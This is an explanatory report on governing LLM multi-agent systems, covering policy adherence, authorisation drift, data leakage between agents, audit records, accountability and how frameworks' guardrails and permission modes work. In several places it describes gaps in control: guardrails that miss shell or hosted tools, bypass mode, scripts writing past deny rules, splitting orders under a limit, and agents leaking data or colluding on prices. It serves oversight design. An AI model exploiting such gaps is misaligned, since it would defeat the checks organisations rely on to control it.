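# Governance and Oversight of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems: Policy Adherence, Traceability and Accountability

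## Multi-agent systems, policies and accountability: the basic terms

An LLM-based multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by exchanging messages, sharing memory or delegating work to one another. Companies already use agents to draft internal reports, answer compliance questionnaires and screen job applicants, according to case studies in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Governance of these systems concerns whether the agents follow their organisation's rules, whether anyone can reconstruct what they did, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

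### How a multi-agent system runs

An agent is a language model that chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools. The model receives its standing instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. It only produces text, which may include a request to search a database, run code or send an email. Software around the model, called scaffolding, executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing. Many agents also have a memory of stored text that the software can bring back in a later step or session. An agent differs from a fixed workflow, which may use the same model and tools, because the model decides the order of the steps during the run instead of following an order set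 by a programmer. Two runs of the same task can therefore follow different steps.

When several agents work together, an orchestrator often splits the task, assigns the parts and passes results between the agents. A handoff is the transfer of a task from one agent to another, often along with control over what happens next. For the orchestrator, calling another agent can be much like calling a tool, since it sends text and gets text back. The receiving agent generally has only the handoff message and its own instructions and memory to work from.

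*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) presents an industry blueprint that divides the orchestrator's work further. A planning unit decides which tasks are necessary and in what order, and a policy unit attaches constraints such as lending regulations. A control unit synchronises the agents, and a state unit keeps checkpoints and activity logs.

Reid and colleagues contrast the hub-and-spoke layout with a swarm, which has no central agent. Agents in a swarm talk directly to one another and decide together how to divide the work. Passing every message through an orchestrator gives the organisation an obvious place to put checks and keep records, but it also makes the orchestrator a bottleneck. The other agents generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly or words a handoff poorly, everything downstream is affected. Agents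 in a swarm can build on one another's work without waiting for a coordinator, but they can also reinforce one another's mistakes, and an investigator has to reconstruct the run from many conversations. In mixed layouts, agents address each other through the orchestrator.

The layout also affects privacy. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an earlier study, MAMA, which compared six communication layouts and found that the denser and more centralised ones leaked more personal information from the agents' memory. A central hub makes messages easier to check, but it may also increase these leaks.

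### A rule that no single agent breaks

Suppose a company runs three agents: an orchestrator, a data agent that reads customer records, and a mail agent that sends messages to people outside the company. Under the company's rules, no customer data may leave the company without a staff member's approval.

An account manager asks the system to write to a courier firm about last week's late deliveries. The orchestrator requests the late orders from the data agent, which queries the database and returns a table of order numbers, names, home addresses and telephone numbers. The orchestrator drafts a complaint, pastes the table underneath and instructs the mail agent to send the message, which it does.

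The data agent had permission to read those records and sent nothing outside the company. The mail agent had permission to write to outside addresses and never opened the database. The orchestrator did its job of passing text along. Yet customer data left the company without anyone's approval. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) discuss the same two steps, a database read followed by an external email, in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, and point out that inspecting either step alone would not reveal the violation.

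This can happen without an attacker. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests teams without malicious agents on ordinary tasks, uses the term authorisation drift for a run in which a constraint weakens or disappears before it reaches the agent that should follow it. Its principle is that delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user gave but may not widen it, and that finishing a draft does not give an agent permission to send it. In the courier case, the approval condition may have been in the orchestrator's instructions but left out of the handoff.

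The mail agent could have recognised the problem if it had known where the table came from. Provenance is a record of which earlier messages, data and approvals influenced an action. Each agent's separate permissions do not provide this record. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats authority as something to determine across the whole workflow, beginning with the person who started it. Agents further down the chain can access data only if that person has a right to it, but that right alone is not enough. Letting each agent act only under its own identity is the cautious option, but it may prevent the agents from finishing the task.

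A leak is harder to see when it is split across several messages. Suppose the mail agent sends a supplier a list of customer numbers and names, and a week later a list of customer numbers and products. Neither list shows who bought what, but the two together do. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional leakage and tests for it by giving each agent one harmless partial table. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formalizes the problem for agents that work one after another. Let S_i be the private information of agent i and O_i its output. The mutual information I(O_i; S_i) measures how much O_i reveals about S_i, and a designer can require I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i for every agent, where ε_i is that agent's privacy budget. The paper's analysis shows that the whole pipeline can still leak significantly more than these budgets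 suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, per-step controls address compositional leakage less than any other kind of leak.

### Policy adherence, traceability and accountability

A policy is a rule, set by the organisation running the system, about what agents may, must or must not do. Policy adherence is how closely the system's actions, not only its final answers, follow the policy. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of a coordinator and workers in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, checking whether they leaked private data that the task did not require. The teams' final outputs leaked data in 27.2 per cent of runs, compared with 43.2 per cent for single agents. However, messages between the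 agents leaked data in 68.8 per cent of runs. Counting final outputs, messages and shared memory together, 68.9 per cent of runs had a leak. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed a leak in 41.7 per cent of all runs. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are not a guide to current systems.

Whether such internal messages violate a policy depends on the policy's wording. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply strict data minimisation, under which an agent should receive only what its part of the task requires. The rule in the courier example covers data leaving the company, so sending a table from the data agent to the orchestrator does not break it.

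A trace is the ordered record of the messages, inputs, tool calls, results and handoffs in a run. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what happened, in what order and under whose authority. Technical standards differ on how much the term covers. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) compares several and finds that ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard for software life cycles, requires only a relationship between items such as requirements and tasks. A design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, goes further and calls for the ability to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they were taken. Even with such a record, someone must still judge whether the action was justified.

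Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that there must be some mechanism for questioning that person or organisation, such as an internal review, a regulator or a court.

A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the data agent happens to return only order numbers. The letter follows the policy, but the company keeps no logs and has put nobody in charge, so it can neither show this nor name anyone who would have answered for a breach. A second company has complete logs of how the customer table went out without approval, but nobody has the job of reading them and every manager says another department is responsible. A third company has made its head of customer service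 answerable for the system. She apologises to the customers and the company compensates them, but it has lost the logs and cannot establish which agent added the table. This accountability is weak because an explanation without records is largely guesswork, which is why Ojewale and colleagues include records in their account of accountability.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

It could be hard to say who was responsible for the courier letter even with a perfect trace, because "responsible" has several meanings. It can describe the component that caused the failure, the person assigned to oversee the system, or the party liable in law. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take these meanings from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, along with a fourth, moral responsibility, which concerns whether someone deserves blame.

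Several things can be causally responsible for the same outcome. Under the test that Porter and colleagues suggest, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The data agent's overfull table and the orchestrator's handoff without the approval condition both pass this test. Failure attribution is narrower because it means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. In a case like this one, the answer depends partly on which safeguard the investigator thinks should have prevented the failure.

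Responsibility for oversight comes with a role. The company may have told the account manager to check outgoing letters, or appointed a supervisor for all its agents. Porter and colleagues argue that such a duty should be clear and achievable. A supervisor could not have stopped the letter if the system never showed it to them.

The company would most plausibly be liable. No legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, so the customers cannot sue the mail agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a model for groups of agents, since the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible, as an employer can be for an employee, without having contributed to the cause. The two statements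 are compatible if someone the liable party is responsible for caused the outcome. How far that reasoning applies to software agents is a separate legal question.

Confusing the three senses can put unfair blame on the person closest to the failure. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues use the terms "liability sink" and "moral crumple zone" for people in that position. Multi-agent systems carry the same risk. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that an orchestrator has nominal authority but little view of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the action without knowing the wider context. Neither agent is a satisfactory place to assign responsibility, and it is easy to blame a human operator at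 the edge of the system instead.

### Where a rule can be applied

The company in the example could apply its rule at six points:

- In the prompt, it tells each agent in words not to send customer data without approval, which makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.
- Through permissions, it limits the data and tools that an agent can use at all, for instance by removing the mail agent's right to write to outside addresses.
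- A guardrail, which may be code or another model, checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and might flag a message that contains home addresses.
- External enforcement is a check outside the agent that can stop the email before it takes effect.
- At an approval gate, the system waits for a person to allow or refuse the email.
- In a later audit, someone compares the trace with the policy, by which time the courier firm has the data.

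These measures overlap, and a company can combine them. An external check is complete only if no action can take effect without passing through it, a property called complete mediation. For example, an agent that can write and run its own code might send an email without using the official mail tool, and a check on that tool would miss the email. IMDA recommends system-level controls over prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that a model may be better at judging harms that fixed rules cannot easily define. Kaptein and colleagues go further and argue that neither prompts nor ordinary permissions can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. They are also wary of approval gates, since a reviewer with a long log and little time may approve whatever appears.

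### One organisation or several

Throughout this report, a single organisation configures and deploys all the agents, a setting that Reid and colleagues call a governed environment. The organisation can set one policy for all the agents, give each an identity, collect every trace and switch the system off, but it still depends on outsiders. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an assistant prepares a report from approved records and may process them locally or through a hosted service. The hosted option passes the records to another service well before the report goes to anyone.

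Much of this control disappears when agents belong to different owners. If the courier firm has an agent that reads incoming mail, the company cannot inspect that agent's memory or make it delete the table. IMDA notes that outcomes become harder to test and anticipate across organisational boundaries, especially without access to the other system's inner workings. The owners may also want different things. IMDA mentions that pricing agents from separate firms could observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Contracts and shared technical standards then have to provide some of the control that a single management could exercise by itself. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, takes a more restrictive approach and by default confines agents in outside vendors' software to the vendor's own platform.

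### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these systems comes from several kinds of source, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to look for agreement between different methods because each has weaknesses. Literature surveys show what researchers have studied and neglected, though their conclusions are only as good as the studies they cover. A software framework's documentation shows which controls and records its developer offers, but not whether a customer has turned them on. Researchers can use a formal model to prove that a check catches every violation of a certain type, provided that the real system satisfies the model's assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as an added approval gate, on particular tasks and models, but their numbers go out of date quickly.

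Records of deployed products reflect ordinary use more closely, but companies decide much of what becomes public. An incident investigation can show that a failure is possible and how someone discovered it, but a handful of incidents isn't enough to estimate how often it occurs. Laws and standards set out what organisations must do or what a standards body recommends, and the other kinds of evidence are needed to find out whether organisations do it.

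## What literature surveys report about compliance, traceability and accountability

Literature surveys from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that an organisation should judge a multi-agent system by its whole run and not only by its final output. They describe many proposed methods but report few measurements of how well these work. None of the five main surveys tests a control of its own.

### How the surveys chose their sources

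Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto is the lead author of two of the surveys. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) apply a framework called trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) to teams of agents. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ask what organisations should record about agents and how anyone can verify the records. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) look for connections between agent evaluations, official standards and the software that controls agents. The remaining two surveys are the orchestration blueprint by Adimulam and colleagues and the risk analysis by Reid and colleagues. The risk analysis is a guide for practitioners, and its main conclusion is that individually safe agents are not necessarily safe as a group.

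| Survey | Number of sources | Method of selection | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues, TRiSM review | 180 studies from a shortlist of 250 | Keyword search of six databases for January 2022 to May 2025, then a full reading | Agents need controls throughout their life cycle, but the field has no agreed way to measure safe operation |
| Raza and colleagues, transparency survey | No count | Keyword search for 2017 to 2025 | Organisations must plan their records before deployment |
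| Koch and Wellbrock | 24: 15 papers and 9 official documents | Eight groups of search terms on 17 April 2026, then selection by relevance to four questions | No single body of work connects obligations, actions and proof |
| Adimulam and colleagues | 17 references | None stated | Reliability depends on the orchestrator as well as the agents |

The quality of the sources varies. Four people independently rated each study in the TRiSM review on its aims, methods, relevance and contribution, although the review also uses blogs and websites. Koch and Wellbrock coded each source by hand on eight points, such as where control takes place and which type of failure dominates. Their nine official documents include five ISO standards, which they know mainly from public summaries because the full texts are not openly accessible. Another is a summary of Stanford's AI Index, which tracks AI progress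 and is not a governance standard. Adimulam and colleagues all work for the company Skan AI, and their references include press releases and company blogs.

Several surveys appeared in the second half of 2026. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, compare power grids, autonomous vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks. They find the same gaps in all four, including a lack of standard evaluations and inadequate human oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) connects attacks on agents with governance and controls across the life cycle. Two surveys from November, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), cite recent work on failure attribution, provenance and compliance auditing, so research on these subjects is growing.

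### Do agents follow policy?

The surveys give no general figure for how often agents break an organisation's rules, but some quote benchmark results for particular tasks. For example, Al-Refai and colleagues cite a test in which web agents completed 24.3 per cent of tasks, but only 15.0 per cent without breaking a policy.

General safety tests cannot fill this gap, because a harmless action can still break a rule. For example, an agent that buys office chairs from an unapproved supplier may do no damage. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) therefore separates compliance with an organisation's rules from general safety. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (June 2026) reported that no existing benchmark systematically tested whether agents follow required procedures from start to finish. It introduced such a benchmark for multi-agent systems, MAC-Bench, in which completing the task conflicts directly with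 following the rules.

The surveys' material on policy adherence is mostly advice on how to achieve it. The TRiSM review recommends that the orchestrator require approval before an agent deletes or alters important data. It also recommends limiting each agent's tools by role, running risky actions in a sandbox, and making agents delete personal data after a task. In Adimulam and colleagues' account, the orchestrator's policy unit defines the rules and "service agents" enforce them during the run. Koch and Wellbrock also treat the orchestrator as the main place for live controls. They follow Kaptein and colleagues on the limits of prompts and fixed permissions.

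The surveys differ on who or what should do the checking. The TRiSM review discusses "guardian agents" that watch the other agents and block forbidden actions. Reid and colleagues give reasons for caution about this approach, since agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses and fail together, and agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The TRiSM review describes such a failure in ChatDev, where agents with different roles write software together. A planning error led to a faulty design, and the planner, coder and tester all approved one another's work. A guardian agent built on a different model, or a check written in ordinary code, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

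### From written obligations to concrete actions

Koch and Wellbrock's main finding is what they call the governance-to-action closure gap. Standards and company policies define what is required, and evaluations show whether the results were acceptable. Neither specifies where in a run software could block, change or hold a particular action, or what evidence would later prove that it did. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation but does not specify where in a program to check a spending limit.

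One framework in the survey literature divides the oversight of LLM-based multi-agent systems into four layers. Evaluation covers what happened, governance covers what should happen, orchestration covers what is allowed to happen now, and assurance covers how someone can prove it later. A company can do well in one layer and badly in another. For example, it may have a clear approval policy but no software that applies it.

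Not every rule belongs in a live check, so Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for deciding where to put one:

- **Observability:** can the system see the relevant event before or at the moment of the action?
- **Decidability:** is the rule clear enough for software to apply without unacceptable ambiguity?
- **Timeliness:** can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
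- **Attestability:** if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the relevant evidence?

A rule is a candidate for a check during the run if the first three answers are all yes. If any of them is no but the fourth is yes, the company should rely mainly on later audit. If the fourth is also no, the company has to address the risk in the system's design or leave the decision to people.

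Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to a purchasing agent that compares quotes, drafts orders and writes to suppliers. One rule requires human approval for purchases above a set amount. The system can read the amount before it sends an order, compare it with the limit and pause until someone decides. It can also record who approved the order and when. The answer to all four of the test's questions is yes, so the company should check the rule while the agent is running and keep the evidence for an audit.

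Enforcing even a rule as clear as this depends on what information the check uses. If the limit is £10,000 and the agent splits a £12,000 purchase into two orders of £6,000, each order passes. Catching the split requires keeping records of earlier orders and adding related ones together, and deciding which orders are related may take some judgement.

Another rule in the scenario is that the supplier ranking should remain fair and open to challenge. The ranking is available to the system before it places an order, so it could pause then. But it cannot easily determine whether the ranking is fair, because people may reasonably disagree about how much weight to give price, reliability or a supplier's size. The company can still save the criteria, scores and an explanation so that reviewers can examine them later and suppliers can object. Koch and Wellbrock therefore assign this rule to human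 judgement, supported by periodic audits. Their formula alone would assign it only to later audit, so the full test depends on more than the four yes-or-no answers.

The rule from the courier example, that no customer data may leave the company without approval, falls somewhere in between. Software can recognise a table of home addresses fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with a sentence that identifies a customer by describing an unusual order. The company could block the obvious cases automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person.

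Koch and Wellbrock also describe three ways in which the purchasing system could go wrong:

- The agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved company, because nothing checks the list of approved suppliers at the moment of sending.
- The agent waits for approval as it should, but the system does not record who gave it or what information they had.
- A broad rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one that the company needs in an emergency.

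More checks would not help in the emergency case and could make it worse. According to Koch and Wellbrock, many requirements that are hard to decide automatically are "misplaced" live rules rather than failed ones.

The test is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, but it has not been validated. The purchasing agent is an invented scenario, and the study contains no new experimental data. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that placing a rule involves interpretation, and they leave it to future work to test whether different people would place the same rule the same way.

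### Can the agents' actions be reconstructed?

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum evidence record with seven elements for any action that changes something outside the system. They argue that a company's governance claims are hard to check if it cannot produce this record for a risky action. The table below applies the elements to the courier email.

| Element of the record | What it could hold in the courier example |
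|---|---|
| Identity and scope of authority | The mail agent's account, the account manager it acted for, and its permission to write to outside addresses |
| Policy and decision | The version of the customer-data rule and the verdict: allow, rewrite or block |
| State before the action | Whether anyone had approved the email at that moment |
| Proposed action and its parameters | The recipient, the text and the table |
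| Result of the check and any exception | The approval, or a note that no check took place |
| Link to the outside effect | The ID of the sent email |
| Link to the trace, with optional proof | A trace number and, where necessary, proof that the guardrail ran |

This record would show that the mail agent sent a table to the courier firm without approval. It might not show that the table came from the customer database, because none of the seven elements explicitly covers the origin of the data. To find the origin, an investigator would have to follow the link to the full trace. This limitation matters in multi-agent systems because the agent that takes an action often received its material from another agent.

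The transparency survey proposes a similar record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan, the alternatives the agent rejected, references to its sources, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and any guardrails it triggered. It also includes signatures, timestamps and estimates of energy use. Software would release a decision only if the signatures and hashes (digital fingerprints of the records) were valid, the plan matched the trace closely enough, and measured differences between groups of people stayed below a limit. Raza and colleagues do not say what the thresholds should be. They suggest linking the packets of different agents to show how material passed between them, which would help an investigator trace the table in the courier email.

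The two lists serve somewhat different purposes. The packet shows more of how an agent reached its decision, but has no separate entry for who approved an action or the authority behind it. Koch and Wellbrock's record covers authority and approval but not rejected plans. *AGL-1* (2026), a third proposal, includes the outcome of any attempt to reverse or repair the action, which neither list includes. The word "minimum" in such proposals therefore reflects what their designers want to prove, not an agreed standard.

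The surveys also disagree about the value of an agent's written reasoning. According to the TRiSM review, saving the agents' step-by-step reasoning and messages creates an audit trail of how a decision came about. The transparency survey warns that an agent's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its action, and recommends treating them as hypotheses to check against the record of tool calls. Koch and Wellbrock's evidence record does not require written reasoning. The transparency survey's approach seems more suitable for an audit, since a tool call shows what the agent did even when its explanation is wrong.

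One of the transparency survey's own measures shows how much a simple check can leave out. Let D_cite be the set of documents that an agent cites in its answer and D_ret the set that it retrieved. The survey defines a consistency score as

A_f = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max(1, |D_cite|).

If an agent cites four documents but retrieved only three of them, it scores 0.75. The score can expose an invented source, but an agent that misrepresents a document it retrieved can still score 1.

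Tools for studying several agents together are particularly scarce. The transparency survey rates eight families of interpretability methods, which inspect how a system works internally. Only two cover multi-agent behaviour. Provenance graphs get a moderate rating, and causal interventions, in which researchers change one step and run the task again, get a limited one. These ratings are the survey's own assessment, not experimental results.

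Ordinary logs may not be enough for an audit either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers design logs for their own use during an incident, whereas auditors may need to establish much later who authorised an action. It argues that audit records should have a fixed structure, cover the full decision, reveal tampering and remain usable when some information is missing. The TRiSM review similarly recommends logs that nobody can alter, and mentions blockchains as one option. Such protection only preserves what the system recorded, so a tamper-proof log of the courier email would be of little use if it left out the handoff.

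### Can responsibility be assigned across components?

The surveys discuss how to find the component behind a failure more than how to decide who is accountable for it. The TRiSM review recommends labelling each log entry with the agent's role, so that an auditor could notice, for example, a reviewer agent that keeps approving doubtful work. The transparency survey notes that an investigator may need to attribute an outcome to the whole team, a single agent or a tool. In the courier case, an investigator might examine the team's handoffs, the orchestrator's decision to include the table, and the database tool that returned too much data.

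It is not always possible to single out one component. The six failure modes that Reid and colleagues describe help to explain why:

- In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads as others build on it.
- In a communication failure, agents lose or misunderstand information as they pass it on.
- Monoculture collapse occurs when agents that depend on similar models fail in the same way.
- Conformity bias leads agents to agree with one another when they should question a mistake.
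- With a deficient theory of mind, an agent misjudges what another agent knows or intends to do.
- Mixed motives lead agents to pursue their own objectives at the expense of the shared one.

A cascading failure may have an identifiable starting point. In a monoculture collapse, every agent may have made the same error, so it may be more useful to investigate the decision to use one model throughout. People in the organisation are responsible for that decision, and it may not appear in the trace of a run.

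Some surveys do not clearly separate causation from accountability. Al-Refai and colleagues, for example, describe accountability as assigning actions and failures to responsible actors or system components, but a component that causes a failure cannot compensate a customer for it. The TRiSM review says that organisations should keep clear responsibility for their AI systems, and it recommends boards with legal, ethical, security and other experts to oversee them. It does not explain how a board should divide responsibility between, say, the team that wrote the orchestrator and the department that used it.

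*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) cites earlier work that lists five conditions for meaningful accountability: investigators must be able to recover actions, cover the system's whole life cycle, check actions against policy, attribute responsibility and trust the evidence. These conditions leave out part of what an affected person needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that technical controls create accountability only if users, auditors, operators and affected outsiders can connect those controls to authority, evidence and a remedy.

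The same paper, however, cites research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that keeping records for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and meet resistance within an organisation. A complete trace of the courier run would also document much of the account manager's work, so the company would have to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### The two metrics in the TRiSM review

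The TRiSM review presents two metrics as new: the Component Synergy Score (CSS), meant to measure how well agents work together, and Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE), meant to measure how correctly and efficiently they use tools. It describes both in words but gives no formula or test for either. Al-Refai and colleagues provide formulas, which they credit to a June 2024 white paper from the company RagaAI. That paper predates the TRiSM review, so the metrics do not appear to have been new.

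The formula for tool use is

TUE = α × (tool selection accuracy) + β × (tool usage efficiency) + γ × (API call precision).

The last term measures whether the agent supplied suitable parameters in its calls to outside software. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ, and this choice can decide which system gets the higher TUE score, so a score is hard to interpret without its weights. Suppose system A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three parts, and system B scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weights that add up to 1, B scores higher, by about 0.83 to 0.77. If the weights are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, A scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.81.

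The formula for collaboration is

CSS = (CCUR × WCI) / (1 + CCR).

CCUR is the share of the agents' shared outputs that other agents use, and CCR is the rate of duplicated tasks or deadlocks. WCI measures how smoothly work passes between agents. Al-Refai and colleagues define it as the inverse of the average handoff delay, with 1 for an immediate transfer. But the inverse of zero delay is undefined, and a one-second delay would give a value of 1. The definition would have to be corrected before anyone could use the metric.

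Neither metric measures policy adherence. In the courier example, the agents might score very well while sending customer data to an outside company without approval, because they could still choose suitable tools, fill in the parameters correctly, pass the table along quickly and avoid any conflict. The metrics could still help developers find inefficient systems, but developers would need evidence that higher scores go with better results. Neither the TRiSM review nor Al-Refai and colleagues report testing this, and no independent validation appears to have been published.

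### How much of this is evidence

The surveys acknowledge that they measure little. The TRiSM review describes itself as conceptual, and the transparency survey leaves validation in deployed systems and user studies to future work. The figures in the surveys therefore come from other sources, which vary in quality. For example, Adimulam and colleagues report that agents helped a mortgage lender approve loans twenty times faster, but their source is a company blog post listing case studies. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures speed and does not show whether the agents followed lending rules.

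The imbalance extends to the research that the surveys draw on. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) examined 138 papers on agents and argues that researchers favour easily quantified technical measures over others, including some that matter for real deployments. A survey cannot report how well approval gates or audit records work if few researchers have studied them.

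Agreement among the surveys is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Koch and Wellbrock cite neither the TRiSM review nor the transparency survey, and none of their 24 sources is among the orchestration survey's 17 references, which would normally make agreement more convincing. But the orchestration survey is their only source on orchestration, so when they describe the orchestrator as the place to enforce policy, they are partly repeating a proposal by employees of one company. The two surveys led by Raza share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Much of what the other surveys cite in common is official documents, such as NIST's risk management framework. These documents can explain why the surveys recommend similar controls, but they are not evidence that the controls work.

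Claims about gaps in the literature depend on which works a survey compares. The TRiSM review compares itself with ten earlier surveys in a table and lists only itself as fully covering every subject. The transparency survey has a similar table of thirteen earlier surveys, with the same result. That table omits the TRiSM review, which had already discussed explainability in multi-agent systems.

These gaps can also close quickly. The TRiSM review searched for papers up to May 2025, and Koch and Wellbrock ran their search in April 2026. By June 2026, researchers had introduced MAC-Bench and *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a run's records are sufficient as governance evidence.

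A control may work even if no published evidence supports it. Companies may test their systems privately and have little reason to publish the results, and researchers may not have studied the control. The TRiSM review notes that much of the work on agent safety comes from laboratories or narrow tasks, which leaves performance in ordinary use uncertain. This uncertainty gives an organisation reason to test a control on its own system before relying on it.

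## Which guarantees agent frameworks and protocols provide

An agent framework is a software library that runs each agent's loop, passes messages between agents and executes their tool calls. Companies often build multi-agent systems on one, so its design determines which controls they get without extra work and which they have to write themselves. The main frameworks all offer some way to check an outgoing email like the one to the courier firm, but none guarantees that the check covers every route out of the company. Some also have similar-looking controls that would miss the email.

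### Seven guarantees

The software that coordinates agents could in principle give an organisation seven guarantees:

- Complete mediation: no action takes effect without passing through a check.
- Rules that hold after a handoff: a rule applies to whichever agent eventually takes the action.
- Authority that cannot grow: an agent that receives a task gets no rights that the sender lacked.
- A bound on run length: the system stops after a set number of steps or a set amount of time or money.
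- Separate identities: each agent acts under an identity that other systems can verify.
- A durable, tamper-evident trace: the record outlasts the run, and an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered it.
- Human control: a person can pause a run, approve or refuse an action, resume the run and stop it.

The table compares four frameworks as of early December 2026. Their online guides keep changing, so version numbers are a better reference than dates. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, describes features that need version 1.2.12. Anthropic describes some that need version 0.3.317 of the Claude Agent SDK for TypeScript or 0.2.177 for Python. The *OpenAI Agents security guide* by Arcjet, a security vendor, applies to the OpenAI Agents SDK from version 0.17.0 in JavaScript and 0.19.0 in Python. Microsoft has released version 1.0 of its Agent Framework, the successor to its AutoGen library.

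"Built in" means the control works without extra code. "Developer adds" means the framework has a setting or a designated place for the control, and "absent" means it has neither.

| Guarantee | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Developer adds a check to each tool or step | Developer adds; guardrails cover function tools only | Developer adds, through middleware or tool approval | Developer adds, through hooks and a sandbox |
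| Rules hold after a handoff | Developer adds, inside the tool | Developer adds, on the tool | Developer adds, as tool approval | Built in for permission rules |
| Authority cannot grow | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from limits on some permission modes |
| Bound on run length | Built in, for steps | Built in, for turns | Developer adds turn limits | Developer adds caps on turns and spending; nesting limit built in |
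| Separate identities | Absent | Absent | Absent; a separate toolkit adds them | Absent; labels within a run only |
| Durable, tamper-evident trace | Developer adds durable storage; tamper evidence absent | Tracing built in; tamper evidence absent | Developer adds stored checkpoints; tamper evidence absent | Transcripts built in; tamper evidence absent |
| Human control | Developer adds pauses and storage | Developer adds, tool by tool | Developer adds, tool by tool | Built in, with a callback from the developer |

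### Which actions a check covers

The OpenAI SDK has guardrails for inputs, outputs and tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool guardrail runs on the tool the developer attaches it to, so it still applies when a later agent calls that tool. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

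OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the JavaScript version, explains that an input guardrail runs alongside the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail rejects the request. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish.

Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer has written, but not hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Arcjet notes that they also do not cover handoffs, but can cover some tools from local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. OpenAI's approval gates can pause shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, so a company may need guardrails on some tools and approval gates on others.

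The Claude Agent SDK uses a longer sequence. Anthropic describes six steps for deciding whether a tool call may go ahead:

1. Hooks, which are functions supplied by the developer, can refuse the call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules refuse any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the developer's approval callback, a function that can ask a person.
4. The permission mode settles some of the remaining calls. One mode approves file edits, for example, and "bypass" mode approves nearly everything.
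5. Allow rules approve matching calls.
6. The approval callback decides whatever is left.

A deny rule applies even in bypass mode or when a hook has approved the call. A policy check in the callback is much weaker, because the callback never runs for a tool that an allow rule has already approved. Developers can also misread the list of allowed tools, which does not limit an agent to those tools. A developer who allows only file reading but turns on bypass mode has in effect approved shell commands and file edits as well.

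Some checks depend on how the agent carries out an action. A deny rule can block Claude's file tools and common shell commands from writing to a folder, but a script that Claude runs can still write to it. Blocking that write requires a sandbox in the operating system.

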